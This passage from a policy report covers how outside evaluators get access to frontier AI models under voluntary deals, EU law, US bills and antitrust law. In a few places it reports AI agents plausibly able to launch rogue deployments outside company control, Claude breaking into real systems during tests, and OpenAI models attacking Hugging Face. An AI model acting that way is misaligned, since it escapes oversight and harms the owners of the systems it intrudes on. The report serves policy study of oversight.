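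This weakens a common argument for compulsory access. Even if a law required developers to open their records and model internals, evaluators could not yet use them to prove that a model is safe. Cotra concludes instead that evaluators should concentrate on producing and publishing evidence. She argues that companies' safety claims are currently too vague to confirm or refute, and that other scientists need to see the evidence to develop standards.

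### Whether voluntary access works well enough

Voluntary access has improved quickly. In 2025 Apollo and AISI had less than a week with one of Anthropic's models, and a year later METR spent eleven weeks inside the company. Few legislatures could have expanded access that quickly. Developers and evaluators can also adapt a negotiated arrangement to a particular model, and staff may be more open with invited evaluators than with inspectors.

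Requiring the developer's consent has not prevented critical findings either. METR published its sharp review in October even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automated summary of the pilot study of early 2026, the study concluded that AI agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents operate outside the company's control.

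Preparing for an evaluator can itself uncover problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR and before METR had analysed anything, Anthropic discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

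All these examples come from companies that agreed to take part, which is the main weakness of the case for voluntary access. METR's list of past partners includes neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer. A company with more to hide has more reason to refuse, so the good results may be weak evidence about the developers that most need outside scrutiny. Evaluators are also poorly placed to catch a participant that sets out to mislead them. After reviewing an Anthropic report in 2025, METR said its own practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

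Developers also choose their evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Cotra thinks that publishing evidence and methods would help outsiders spot an overly friendly evaluator. This is harder when the developer can redact the evidence, as the November assessment showed. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but urged Congress to obtain the full version and endorsed a proposal to subpoena Anthropic.

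On the public record, needing the developer's consent seems to have affected METR's conclusions less than it has affected everyone else's ability to check them. It may affect newer evaluators more, especially if the developer pays them and must approve what they publish. No developer is publicly known to have vetoed an evaluator's report, but a veto would probably leave no public trace. Contracts could at least guarantee evaluators the right to announce that a developer had blocked a report, which would not reveal any trade secret.

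## Laws and bills that require access for testing

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a general-purpose AI model and to fine a developer that refuses. In the United States, Congress has several bills on the subject but has passed none, and federal testing still depends on developers' consent.

### The European Commission's power to test

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying with the Act, if the documents the office has already obtained are not enough. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

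The Commission may begin with an informal dialogue about the developer's own tests. To get access, it sends a request with its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline. It can ask for an API or for "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording probably covers helpful-only versions and model internals, though the Act does not name either.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but they must be independent of every AI provider, so OpenAI's staff could not test Claude for the Commission. METR probably could, though it might have to explain why the free model usage it receives from developers does not compromise its independence.

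A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

Only the Commission can start an evaluation, so an independent evaluator with a well-founded suspicion has to persuade it to act. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and one of its recitals suggests that purely internal use does not usually count as putting a model on the market. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were under internal test, so a developer in the same position could argue that the Commission has no right to examine its models.

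### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further on independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet their duties under the Act, and others must show this another way.

The Code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to having independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the external test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the test if it fails to find qualified evaluators "despite early search efforts", such as a public call open for 20 business days. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is generous, because there are few qualified evaluators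 and the developer sets the terms it offers them.

Signatories also promise that, after release, they will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too. Each developer publishes its own selection criteria and chooses among the applicants.

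Evaluators who get this access also receive legal protection. The developer promises not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their testing or for what they publish. In return they must not:

- deliberately disrupt the service;
- misuse confidential user data;
- use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public;
- use their findings as a threat;
- ignore the developer's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

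That procedure can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. This is close to the safe harbour researchers asked for in 2024, but it covers only the evaluators a developer selects.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains all these commitments. Meta refused to sign, and no leading Chinese developer was among the signatories.

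### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. The bill has five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its requirements depend on their revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also hire an independent verification organization,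 a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) entitles the verifier to "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and anything else it reasonably needs. This covers models used internally as well as released ones. The developer may impose security and confidentiality rules that are narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The verifier must report any material limit on its work.

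This clause does not mention the model itself or a version without safeguards. "Systems" probably includes the model, and a verifier could argue that it cannot judge safeguards without seeing what they block. But another clause, which bars states from imposing similar duties, refers to "an AI model, model weights, training data, source code". A developer could argue that Congress would have used the same words in the access clause if it had meant to cover the same things, though a short amendment would settle the question.

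The verifier has to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It gives no method for weighing benefits against this risk. Each verifier proposes its own tests and measures when it applies for a licence, so two verifiers could reach different verdicts on the same model.

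The bill would give verifiers a stronger position than most current contracts give evaluators. They would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit a report before officials saw it. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier another seven to judge whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy, with reasons for each redaction. Officials could challenge redactions they thought excessive. The bill does not give the verifier its own right to publish.

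A developer that refused access would face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, while a single refusal under the bill would have to last at least 600 days to bring a penalty of $600 million. The verifier could not sue for access itself and would have to refer refusals to the federal or state attorneys general. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

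The bill requires a developer to hire a verifier but lets the developer choose which one, so a licensed verifier that no developer hires gets no access. Under the CREATES Act, by contrast, any generic drug company that meets the act's conditions can demand samples.

The bill's duty to hire a verifier would likely begin no earlier than about 18 months after enactment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the duty would begin a year after the department licensed the first verifier with room for a client.

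*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. One of them combined incident reporting with outside audits, a description that fits the FRONTIER Act. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised the full text later, so some of these details may change. The bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

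### The Great American AI Act draft

In June, Obernolte and Trahan had published a much broader discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). They never introduced it in that form, and the FRONTIER Act took over its rules on frontier models.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have required every large developer, not only the biggest, to hire a licensed verifier to check its compliance and the adequacy of its safeguards. It would also have blocked, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

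The FRONTIER Act blocks state law on fewer subjects, but with no end date. Outside auditing is one of those subjects, so a state could no longer require developers to give evaluators access to their models.

### The Hawley and Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in a government testing programme at the Energy Department. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. A developer that did not comply could not release its model, and would owe at least $1 million a day if it did so anyway.

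Of all the measures, this one requires the deepest access and carries the strongest sanction. It also creates the largest security risk, since anyone who stole the weights from the government would have the whole model. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the department has expertise in supercomputing and national security research, but that giving an energy agency control over releases would draw criticism from industry and civil liberties groups. The department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days.

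The bill has not become law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that efforts to pass binding safeguards stalled that month, when Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

### The June 2026 executive order

A June 2026 executive order provides for a voluntary framework under which developers share their most capable models with the federal government before release. According to Lawfare's October analysis, the period is up to 30 days and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are jointly setting up the classified tests, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University.

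CAISI's separate voluntary agreements had expanded by May to cover Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The order sets no penalty for refusing, but developers have reason to think that refusing could have consequences. The export-control order against Fable 5 came in the same month, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Such a system could give officials more leverage than a modest fine would, but developers cannot easily tell what officials want or appeal against their demands. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

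### State laws

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The laws mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law also requires developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators. This puts some pressure on a company that used none, but the law does not require it to give evaluators access.

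Illinois goes further and requires large developers to undergo independent audits, though the Future of Privacy Forum points out that it has no licensing system for the auditors. Virginia considered licensing verifiers but decided to study the idea first. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of those the bill is meant to displace, so the Illinois audit requirement may not last if Congress passes the bill.

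Some developers want a federal law to replace the state ones. OpenAI proposed in June that Congress adopt the main state rules, bar the states from adding others and strengthen CAISI, according to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

### The measures compared

The table includes Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms rather than AI models but has been in use for several years.

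| Measure and status | Who gains access | To what | When | Who pays | Who may publish | On refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 (in force) | The Commission and experts it appoints | General-purpose models, including source code | Mainly after release | The Commission | The Commission, without trade secrets | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, in effect) | Evaluators the developer selects | Models with systemic risk, including versions with few safeguards | Before and after release | Developer gives free access after release | Evaluators, after a limited delay | Developer must show compliance with the Act in another way |
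| FRONTIER Act, verification (bill) | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Very large developers' records, staff and systems | Before and after release, including internal use | Developer | Developer, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act, audit (bill) | An auditor the developer hires | Large developers' records, staff and systems | Every year | Developer | Developer, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
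| Great American AI Act (draft, replaced) | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Large developers' unredacted materials | Every six months | Developer | Findings go to enforcement authorities | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Hawley and Blumenthal (bill) | Energy Department | Code, training data and weights | Before release | Government | The department; some testing is classified | No release; at least $1 million a day for releasing anyway |
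| Executive order (in effect) | Federal agencies | The most capable models | Up to 30 days before release | Government | Government; tests are classified | No formal penalty |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 (in force) | Researchers a regulator approves | Large platforms' internal data | While the platform operates | Researchers fund their own studies | Researchers, who must publish | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |

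Only the Code and Article 40 let outside testers publish their own findings. The Code applies to developers that sign it, so Article 40 is the only one that gives testers a legal right both to get access and to publish independently.

### How Article 40 has worked

Article 40 gives researchers access to internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They can use the data only to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and what the platforms do about them. A request goes through these steps:

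1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base.
2. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who funds the work, can keep the data secure and needs the data for the study.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. It has 80 working days to decide.
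4. The platform has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose another way to meet the request.
5. The regulator rules on the objection within another 15 days.
6. The researcher does the study and publishes the results free of charge.

This procedure solves several problems that independent evaluators have with AI developers. A public body decides who is qualified, and the platform cannot refuse access on the grounds that it dislikes the research question. The platform also has no right to approve the results. The 80 working days are close to the 120 days that the FDA has to decide on a covered product authorization. That would be too long to wait for a test before a model's release, but evaluators could get approval once, in advance, and then test each new model.

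Enforcement has been slow. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, but the detailed rules for requesting internal data took effect only in October 2025. A simpler right to publicly visible data, such as posts and view counts, applied from the start, but platforms obstructed it. The Commission opened an investigation of X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for three breaches, including hindering researchers. X's terms had barred eligible researchers from scraping public data, much as AI developers' terms bar testers from bypassing safeguards. In October 2025 the Commission also preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome.

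The researchers could do little to speed this up because the regulators controlled enforcement. A study of an election is much less useful two years after the vote, and a test of an AI model loses its value even faster. A similar AI law would need a short deadline that evaluators could enforce.

### An industry-funded standards body

Demis Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would work under federal oversight. Developers would pay for the testing but would not choose their own testers.

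The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is already a body of this kind. It gets most of its money from fees and fines on the firms it supervises, writes rules that a federal agency must approve, and can expel firms that break them. It can pay for expertise that a government department might struggle to afford, and a firm that resents an inspection cannot take its fees to another regulator.

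FINRA has this authority because federal law requires almost every firm that deals in securities with the public to join. Without a similar law, an AI standards body would again depend on developers' consent, and a developer could leave after a damaging report. The largest developers, including the one Hassabis runs, would also provide most of the money and expertise, so they could shape the tests to suit their own models. Federal approval of the rules would help only if the officials understood them well enough to notice a bias.

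### What rivals gain

None of these measures gives a rival the right to test another developer's model. Two exclude rivals, because the Commission's experts must be independent of AI providers and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers must be independent of the AI industry. Article 40 similarly requires independence from commercial interests. Under the Code, a developer sets its own criteria and can turn rivals away.

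Two provisions leave a small opening for competitors. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from hiring a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. That would rule out Amazon as Anthropic's auditor but not a rival with no stake in the company, though a developer is unlikely to hire a rival. The executive order lets some outside bodies become "trusted partners". That status has no established criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, so the order neither promises it to rivals nor clearly excludes them.

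A rival could still prompt someone else to investigate. Under the AI Act, a company that builds products on another developer's model can complain to the Commission that the developer has broken the rules. The FRONTIER Act would let any frontier developer confidentially report a critical safety incident, such as the loss of control over a model. Read literally, the bill would require the Commerce Department to review a developer's report even if it concerned a competitor's model, and the department could then order a new assessment. This would make some use of rivals' expertise without giving them special access, but it would also give them a new way to harass each other.

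### Whether regulators have the capacity

Critics doubt that the US government has enough staff to carry out these measures. CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the executive order's tests, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. The White House has proposed cutting the agency's budget by a further $700 million.

The FRONTIER Act would give most of its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill never mentions CAISI, which had the equivalent role in the June draft, and expresses doubt that a new office would do better. The bill would charge fees to cover developer registration but provide no money for licensing verifiers or reading their reports.

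The sponsors' design partly answers this objection, since private verifiers would do the testing and developers would pay them. EU law likewise lets the Commission appoint outside experts. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres, which already do technical work for the government, as independent assessors. But a regulator still needs enough skilled staff to tell a competent verifier from a weak one. That takes fewer people than testing every model, but AI companies can pay them much more than a regulator can.

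### Whether developers would capture the evaluators

A verifier that gets most of its income from one of a handful of developers has a reason to be lenient. Biometric Update reports that Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, has warned that the largest companies' agendas could shape federal AI policy. The same concern applies to the verifiers those companies would hire.

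The FRONTIER Act has several safeguards against this. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved fell short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The department could also order a new assessment to check an earlier one, and the wording seems to allow it to use a different verifier.

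The bill would also make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without some protection, most firms might turn down the work, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity weakens an ordinary incentive to be careful, since a careless verifier would risk only its licence and reputation.

AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, welcomed the result. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, its policy director, Nat Purser, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" but asked for further improvements. Those provisions would be stronger if the government assigned verifiers to developers, or if developers paid into a common fund, as they would under Hassabis's plan.

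### The cost to smaller developers

Compulsory testing could burden a small company more than a large one, because much of the cost is the same regardless of size. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids this with its size limits. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, described its targets as "the handful of companies" that develop the most advanced models. A developer would be subject to the annual audit only if it had spent at least $1 billion over three years, so a $10 million audit would add at most about 3 per cent to its average annual spending. The EU's computing-power threshold for systemic risk is ten times lower, so it can cover smaller companies, but the Code lets them ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

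The size limits can exempt dangerous models. A company's spending is a rough guide to how dangerous its model is, and better methods or distillation can produce a capable model for far less money. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If a company below the thresholds trained a dangerous model, the department could not require outside verification of it without a new law.

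## Whether antitrust law compels or forbids access to models

None of these laws and bills helps a rival whose account a frontier developer has closed, so the rival would have to rely on antitrust law, as generic drug companies did before the CREATES Act. A US claim would probably fail, and an EU claim would have only a slightly better chance. Developers that want to test each other's models worry instead that a court will treat their cooperation as collusion.

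### A rival's claim in the United States

Suppose a developer closes a rival's account because the rival has been running safety tests on the developer's model, and the rival sues for monopolisation. The rival must first define a market that the developer controls.

The narrowest market a rival could allege is access to the model itself. A rival that wants to test how Claude behaves can't substitute another model, and Anthropic controls all access to Claude. But courts define a market by what customers could buy instead, and most of Claude's customers could switch to another developer's model. Such a narrow market would also undermine the rest of the case, because the rival doesn't sell access to Claude, so Anthropic isn't shutting it out of anything it could otherwise sell.

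A broader market, such as chatbots or models sold through an API, includes the products on which the two companies compete, but several developers share it. In a suit against Apple and OpenAI, xAI (2025) proposed a market for generative AI chatbots and alleged that OpenAI controlled at least 80 per cent of it, while Grok had never gained more than a few per cent. The 80 per cent figure comes from the plaintiff and is more than a year old.

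US courts still often start from Judge Learned Hand's 1945 rule of thumb that 90 per cent of a market is enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 per cent is doubtful, and 33 per cent is not enough. On xAI's figure, OpenAI has at least 80 per cent of the market, so it might qualify, but no other developer could. Antitrust law might therefore apply to the developer of the most popular chatbot, which is not necessarily the developer of the most dangerous model. Anthropic, for example, could have withheld Mythos from every rival without much risk of a monopolisation claim.

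If the defendant were OpenAI, the rival would next have to show that the refusal was exclusionary. Most of the largest US developers are based in California, where federal trial courts follow the Ninth Circuit. That court's 2020 decision in *FTC v. Qualcomm* left very little room for such claims. A plaintiff has to show that:

- the defendant ended a voluntary and profitable course of dealing;
- its only conceivable reason was to sacrifice money now and earn more later by excluding competition;
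- it already sells the same product to similar customers.

A rival with a paid account could show a course of dealing and point to other customers whose accounts were still open, which would put it closer to the plaintiff in *Aspen Skiing* than most of the generic drug companies were. But this argument covers only models that developers sell to the public. They don't sell helpful-only versions, model internals or unreleased models that way, so a rival that wanted access to those would have the same difficulty as the plaintiff in *Trinko*.

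This rule could discourage voluntary testing, because a developer that lets rivals test its models and later stops takes a greater legal risk than one that never allowed it.

A rival would find the motive requirement much harder to meet, because a developer could have several reasons to refuse access. It may fear distillation, want to prevent a method for defeating its safeguards from leaking, or be short of computing power. Internal documents could show that these reasons were pretexts, as they may have done in Actelion's case, but the rival would still need to prove harm to competition.

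That would be difficult, since the rival can launch its own model without testing anyone else's. The rival could argue that companies compete partly by publishing comparisons, and that a developer which blocks them has less reason to make its model safer. A court might accept this if a dominant developer banned all comparative testing, but closing one rival's account hardly changes what buyers know if other customers and evaluators can run the same tests.

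A claim against most developers would therefore probably fail for lack of monopoly power, and a claim against OpenAI would probably fail for lack of harm to competition. The essential facilities argument would probably also fail, because a rival can build a competing model without access to OpenAI's.

### Whether an independent evaluator could sue

An independent evaluator such as METR would find it even harder to bring a claim. A private plaintiff must show a loss that results from reduced competition, so it is normally a competitor or a customer in the affected market. In 1992 the Supreme Court let independent repair firms take Kodak to trial for withholding spare parts, but Kodak also sold repairs, so it could win the firms' customers. A developer tests its own models but doesn't sell testing, so it wouldn't gain testing customers by denying METR access.

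The evaluator would have a better case if several developers had agreed to exclude it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act can prohibit such a boycott even if no participant has a monopoly. Developers that set common standards for evaluators should therefore be able to explain why a qualified applicant failed to meet them.

### Abuse of dominance in the EU

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Dominance is easier to prove than monopoly power, because EU courts normally presume it at a market share of 50 per cent and have sometimes found it at about 40. OpenAI is again the company most likely to be found dominant.

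The leading case on refusals to supply is *Bronner* (1998). An Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a larger competitor to deliver its paper through the country's only nationwide home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal would be abusive only if three conditions were met:

- the service was indispensable to the publisher's business, with no actual or potential substitute;
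- the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher;
- the network's owner had no objective justification.

The publisher could also sell its paper by post and in shops, so home delivery was not indispensable. A rival AI developer would fail the test for the same reason it would struggle to show harm in the United States.

The Court relaxed the *Bronner* test in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's display. Enel X, part of an Italian energy group, had an app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. In 2018 it asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, and Google refused. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million in 2021.

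The Court of Justice held that a dominant company may have to give access to its platform even when access is not indispensable to the requester, if it built the platform for other companies to use too. It can be enough that access would make the requester's product more attractive to consumers and that refusal could harm competition. The dominant company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must make access possible within a reasonable time, and may charge for this where appropriate.

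An API is also a platform that a company builds for others to use, so a dominant developer that shut a rival out of its API might be unable to rely on the indispensability requirement. But the judgment concerned an app that would work better for drivers if it ran on Google's system. It fits a software maker such as Windsurf, whose customers wanted Claude inside its coding tool, far better than a company that wants to test Claude, because safety testing doesn't directly make the tester's own product more attractive.

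The relaxed test also probably doesn't extend to versions a developer keeps for its own staff, so a rival seeking model internals or an unreleased model would still have to satisfy *Bronner*. If the developer has already given evaluators a helpful-only version, a rival could argue that this version was built partly for outsiders, but security would be a strong reason to refuse access.

An independent evaluator might have one argument under EU law that doesn't depend on competing with the developer. Article 102 also forbids a dominant company to treat equivalent trading partners differently if this puts some of them at a competitive disadvantage. If a dominant developer admitted one evaluator and rejected an equally qualified one, the second could argue that it was losing work to the first. The developer could reply that it had no interest in which evaluator succeeded, which EU courts treat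 as relevant, or that it could supervise only a few. At best, this argument would get an evaluator equal treatment, so it wouldn't help against a developer that turned every evaluator away.

The EU's Digital Markets Act does little to compel access to models for safety testing. It imposes fixed duties on the largest online platforms, so the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or abuse in each case. But the duties apply only to listed services, such as search engines, app stores, operating systems and virtual assistants, and general-purpose AI models are not on the list. A chatbot might qualify as a virtual assistant. Its owner would then have to let competing products connect to some of its features, but that duty wouldn't extend to letting a rival test the underlying model for dangers.

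### The risk that cooperation looks like collusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements between competitors. Courts condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

Safety is a weaker antitrust defence than developers might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. Mutual testing is easier to defend than a joint slowdown because it can help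 companies make better products and gives customers more information, both of which benefit competition.

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, or a research collaboration if at least three comparable independent efforts remained. Two leading developers might have qualified under the research rule, but an agreement among all the leading developers would not have.

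Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the withdrawal made company lawyers even more cautious. It quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Its authors helped develop legislation on the subject, so they had an interest in presenting the problem as serious.

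Other evidence suggests that the law leaves more room for coordination than this. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, after the guidelines were withdrawn. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to coordinate on safety, Claims Journal reported. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a practising lawyer, writes that several existing routes offer different degrees of protection. Legal uncertainty probably discourages spontaneous contact between researchers more than it discourages projects that lawyers have planned in advance.

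### Safer and riskier forms of mutual testing

No US court has ruled on mutual testing of AI models. The ratings below are based on how courts treat agreements between competitors in other industries.

| Form of cooperation | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company tests a rival's released model on its own initiative | Very low | The companies have not agreed on anything |
| Two companies test each other's released models, choose their own tests and publish separately | Low | Each still decides alone what to sell and when |
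| Companies share details of a flaw that affects all their models | Low, if they share only technical details | Conversations can drift to product plans |
| Rivals test each other's unreleased models | Moderate | They learn about each other's launch dates and new features |
| Companies agree not to release a model until rivals approve it | High | A court could see a limit on output |
| Companies agree to shut out a developer or evaluator | High | This could be a boycott |

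Elon Musk's proposal for early access and regular calls would create at least a moderate antitrust risk, and a greater one if a rival's objection could block a launch. Developers could reduce the risk by limiting the work to safety staff who have no role in pricing or product plans. They could also ask an independent evaluator to run the tests and give each company only the results for its own model.

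Companies that plan ahead can also seek some protection from existing law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees that courts will judge a qualifying joint research venture by the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the actual loss if the members notify the government. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the company's plan.

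Just Security objects that these procedures suit formal contracts and can take months, while researchers may need to warn each other about a new weakness immediately. This is a good reason for faster guidance on emergencies, but it applies less to a standing agreement like the one OpenAI and Anthropic abandoned, because their lawyers had time to negotiate it.

### Buist v. Anthropic

*Buist v. Anthropic* gives developers a reason for caution. The four plaintiffs, whom Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes as AI users in Florida and California, filed a class action in the federal court for Northern California on September 18, 2026. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal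 agreement* (2026), the alleged harm fell on paid subscribers.

The complaint relies on public statements and press reports. Stan describes the sequence it presents:

1. Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, in which he wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver.
2. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption.
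3. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that going ahead without one shows intent. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to, given the Supreme Court's ruling in the engineers' case.

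The plaintiffs still have to show an agreement to slow down. Executives can endorse the same idea without agreeing to act on it, and the work Lehane confirmed was on safety. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers got worse products as a result, which would mean estimating how good the models would otherwise have been.

The case is at an early stage, and no ruling on whether it can go ahead is known. Even a weak suit can worry a company's lawyers because antitrust damages are tripled and each defendant can be liable for the whole amount. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year:

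10 million × $1 × 12 × 3 = $360 million

The plaintiffs could collect all of this from one company. The suit doesn't challenge mutual testing, but a plaintiff could use a testing agreement as evidence if a company delayed a model after hearing from a rival.

### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a narrow exemption on July 23, 2026. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act, are among the cosponsors of the House companion bill (2026).

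The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers more than threat information, although its sponsors present it mainly as a response to Chinese distillation. It also protects companies that give each other "assistance", which it defines to include software, data and personnel. The permitted purposes include "evaluating" and "testing" a listed risk. The bill would therefore probably cover a developer that gave a rival access to a model, even an unreleased one, to test for such a risk. It does not oblige any developer to give access.

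The listed risks are theft or hostile use by countries such as China, help with weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, dangerous self-improvement and unauthorised access. Tests for sycophancy, self-harm or defamation fall outside the list, so part of the 2025 exercise would not have qualified for the exemption. Those tests may well be lawful anyway, but a company would have to defend them under ordinary antitrust law.

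The protection also has strict conditions. A company must prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of what it did had another purpose. OpenAI's comparisons of Claude in 2025 would probably have failed the purpose requirement, because they covered coding and creative writing as well as safety. A rival that receives access must also have controls that limit other uses of what it learns.

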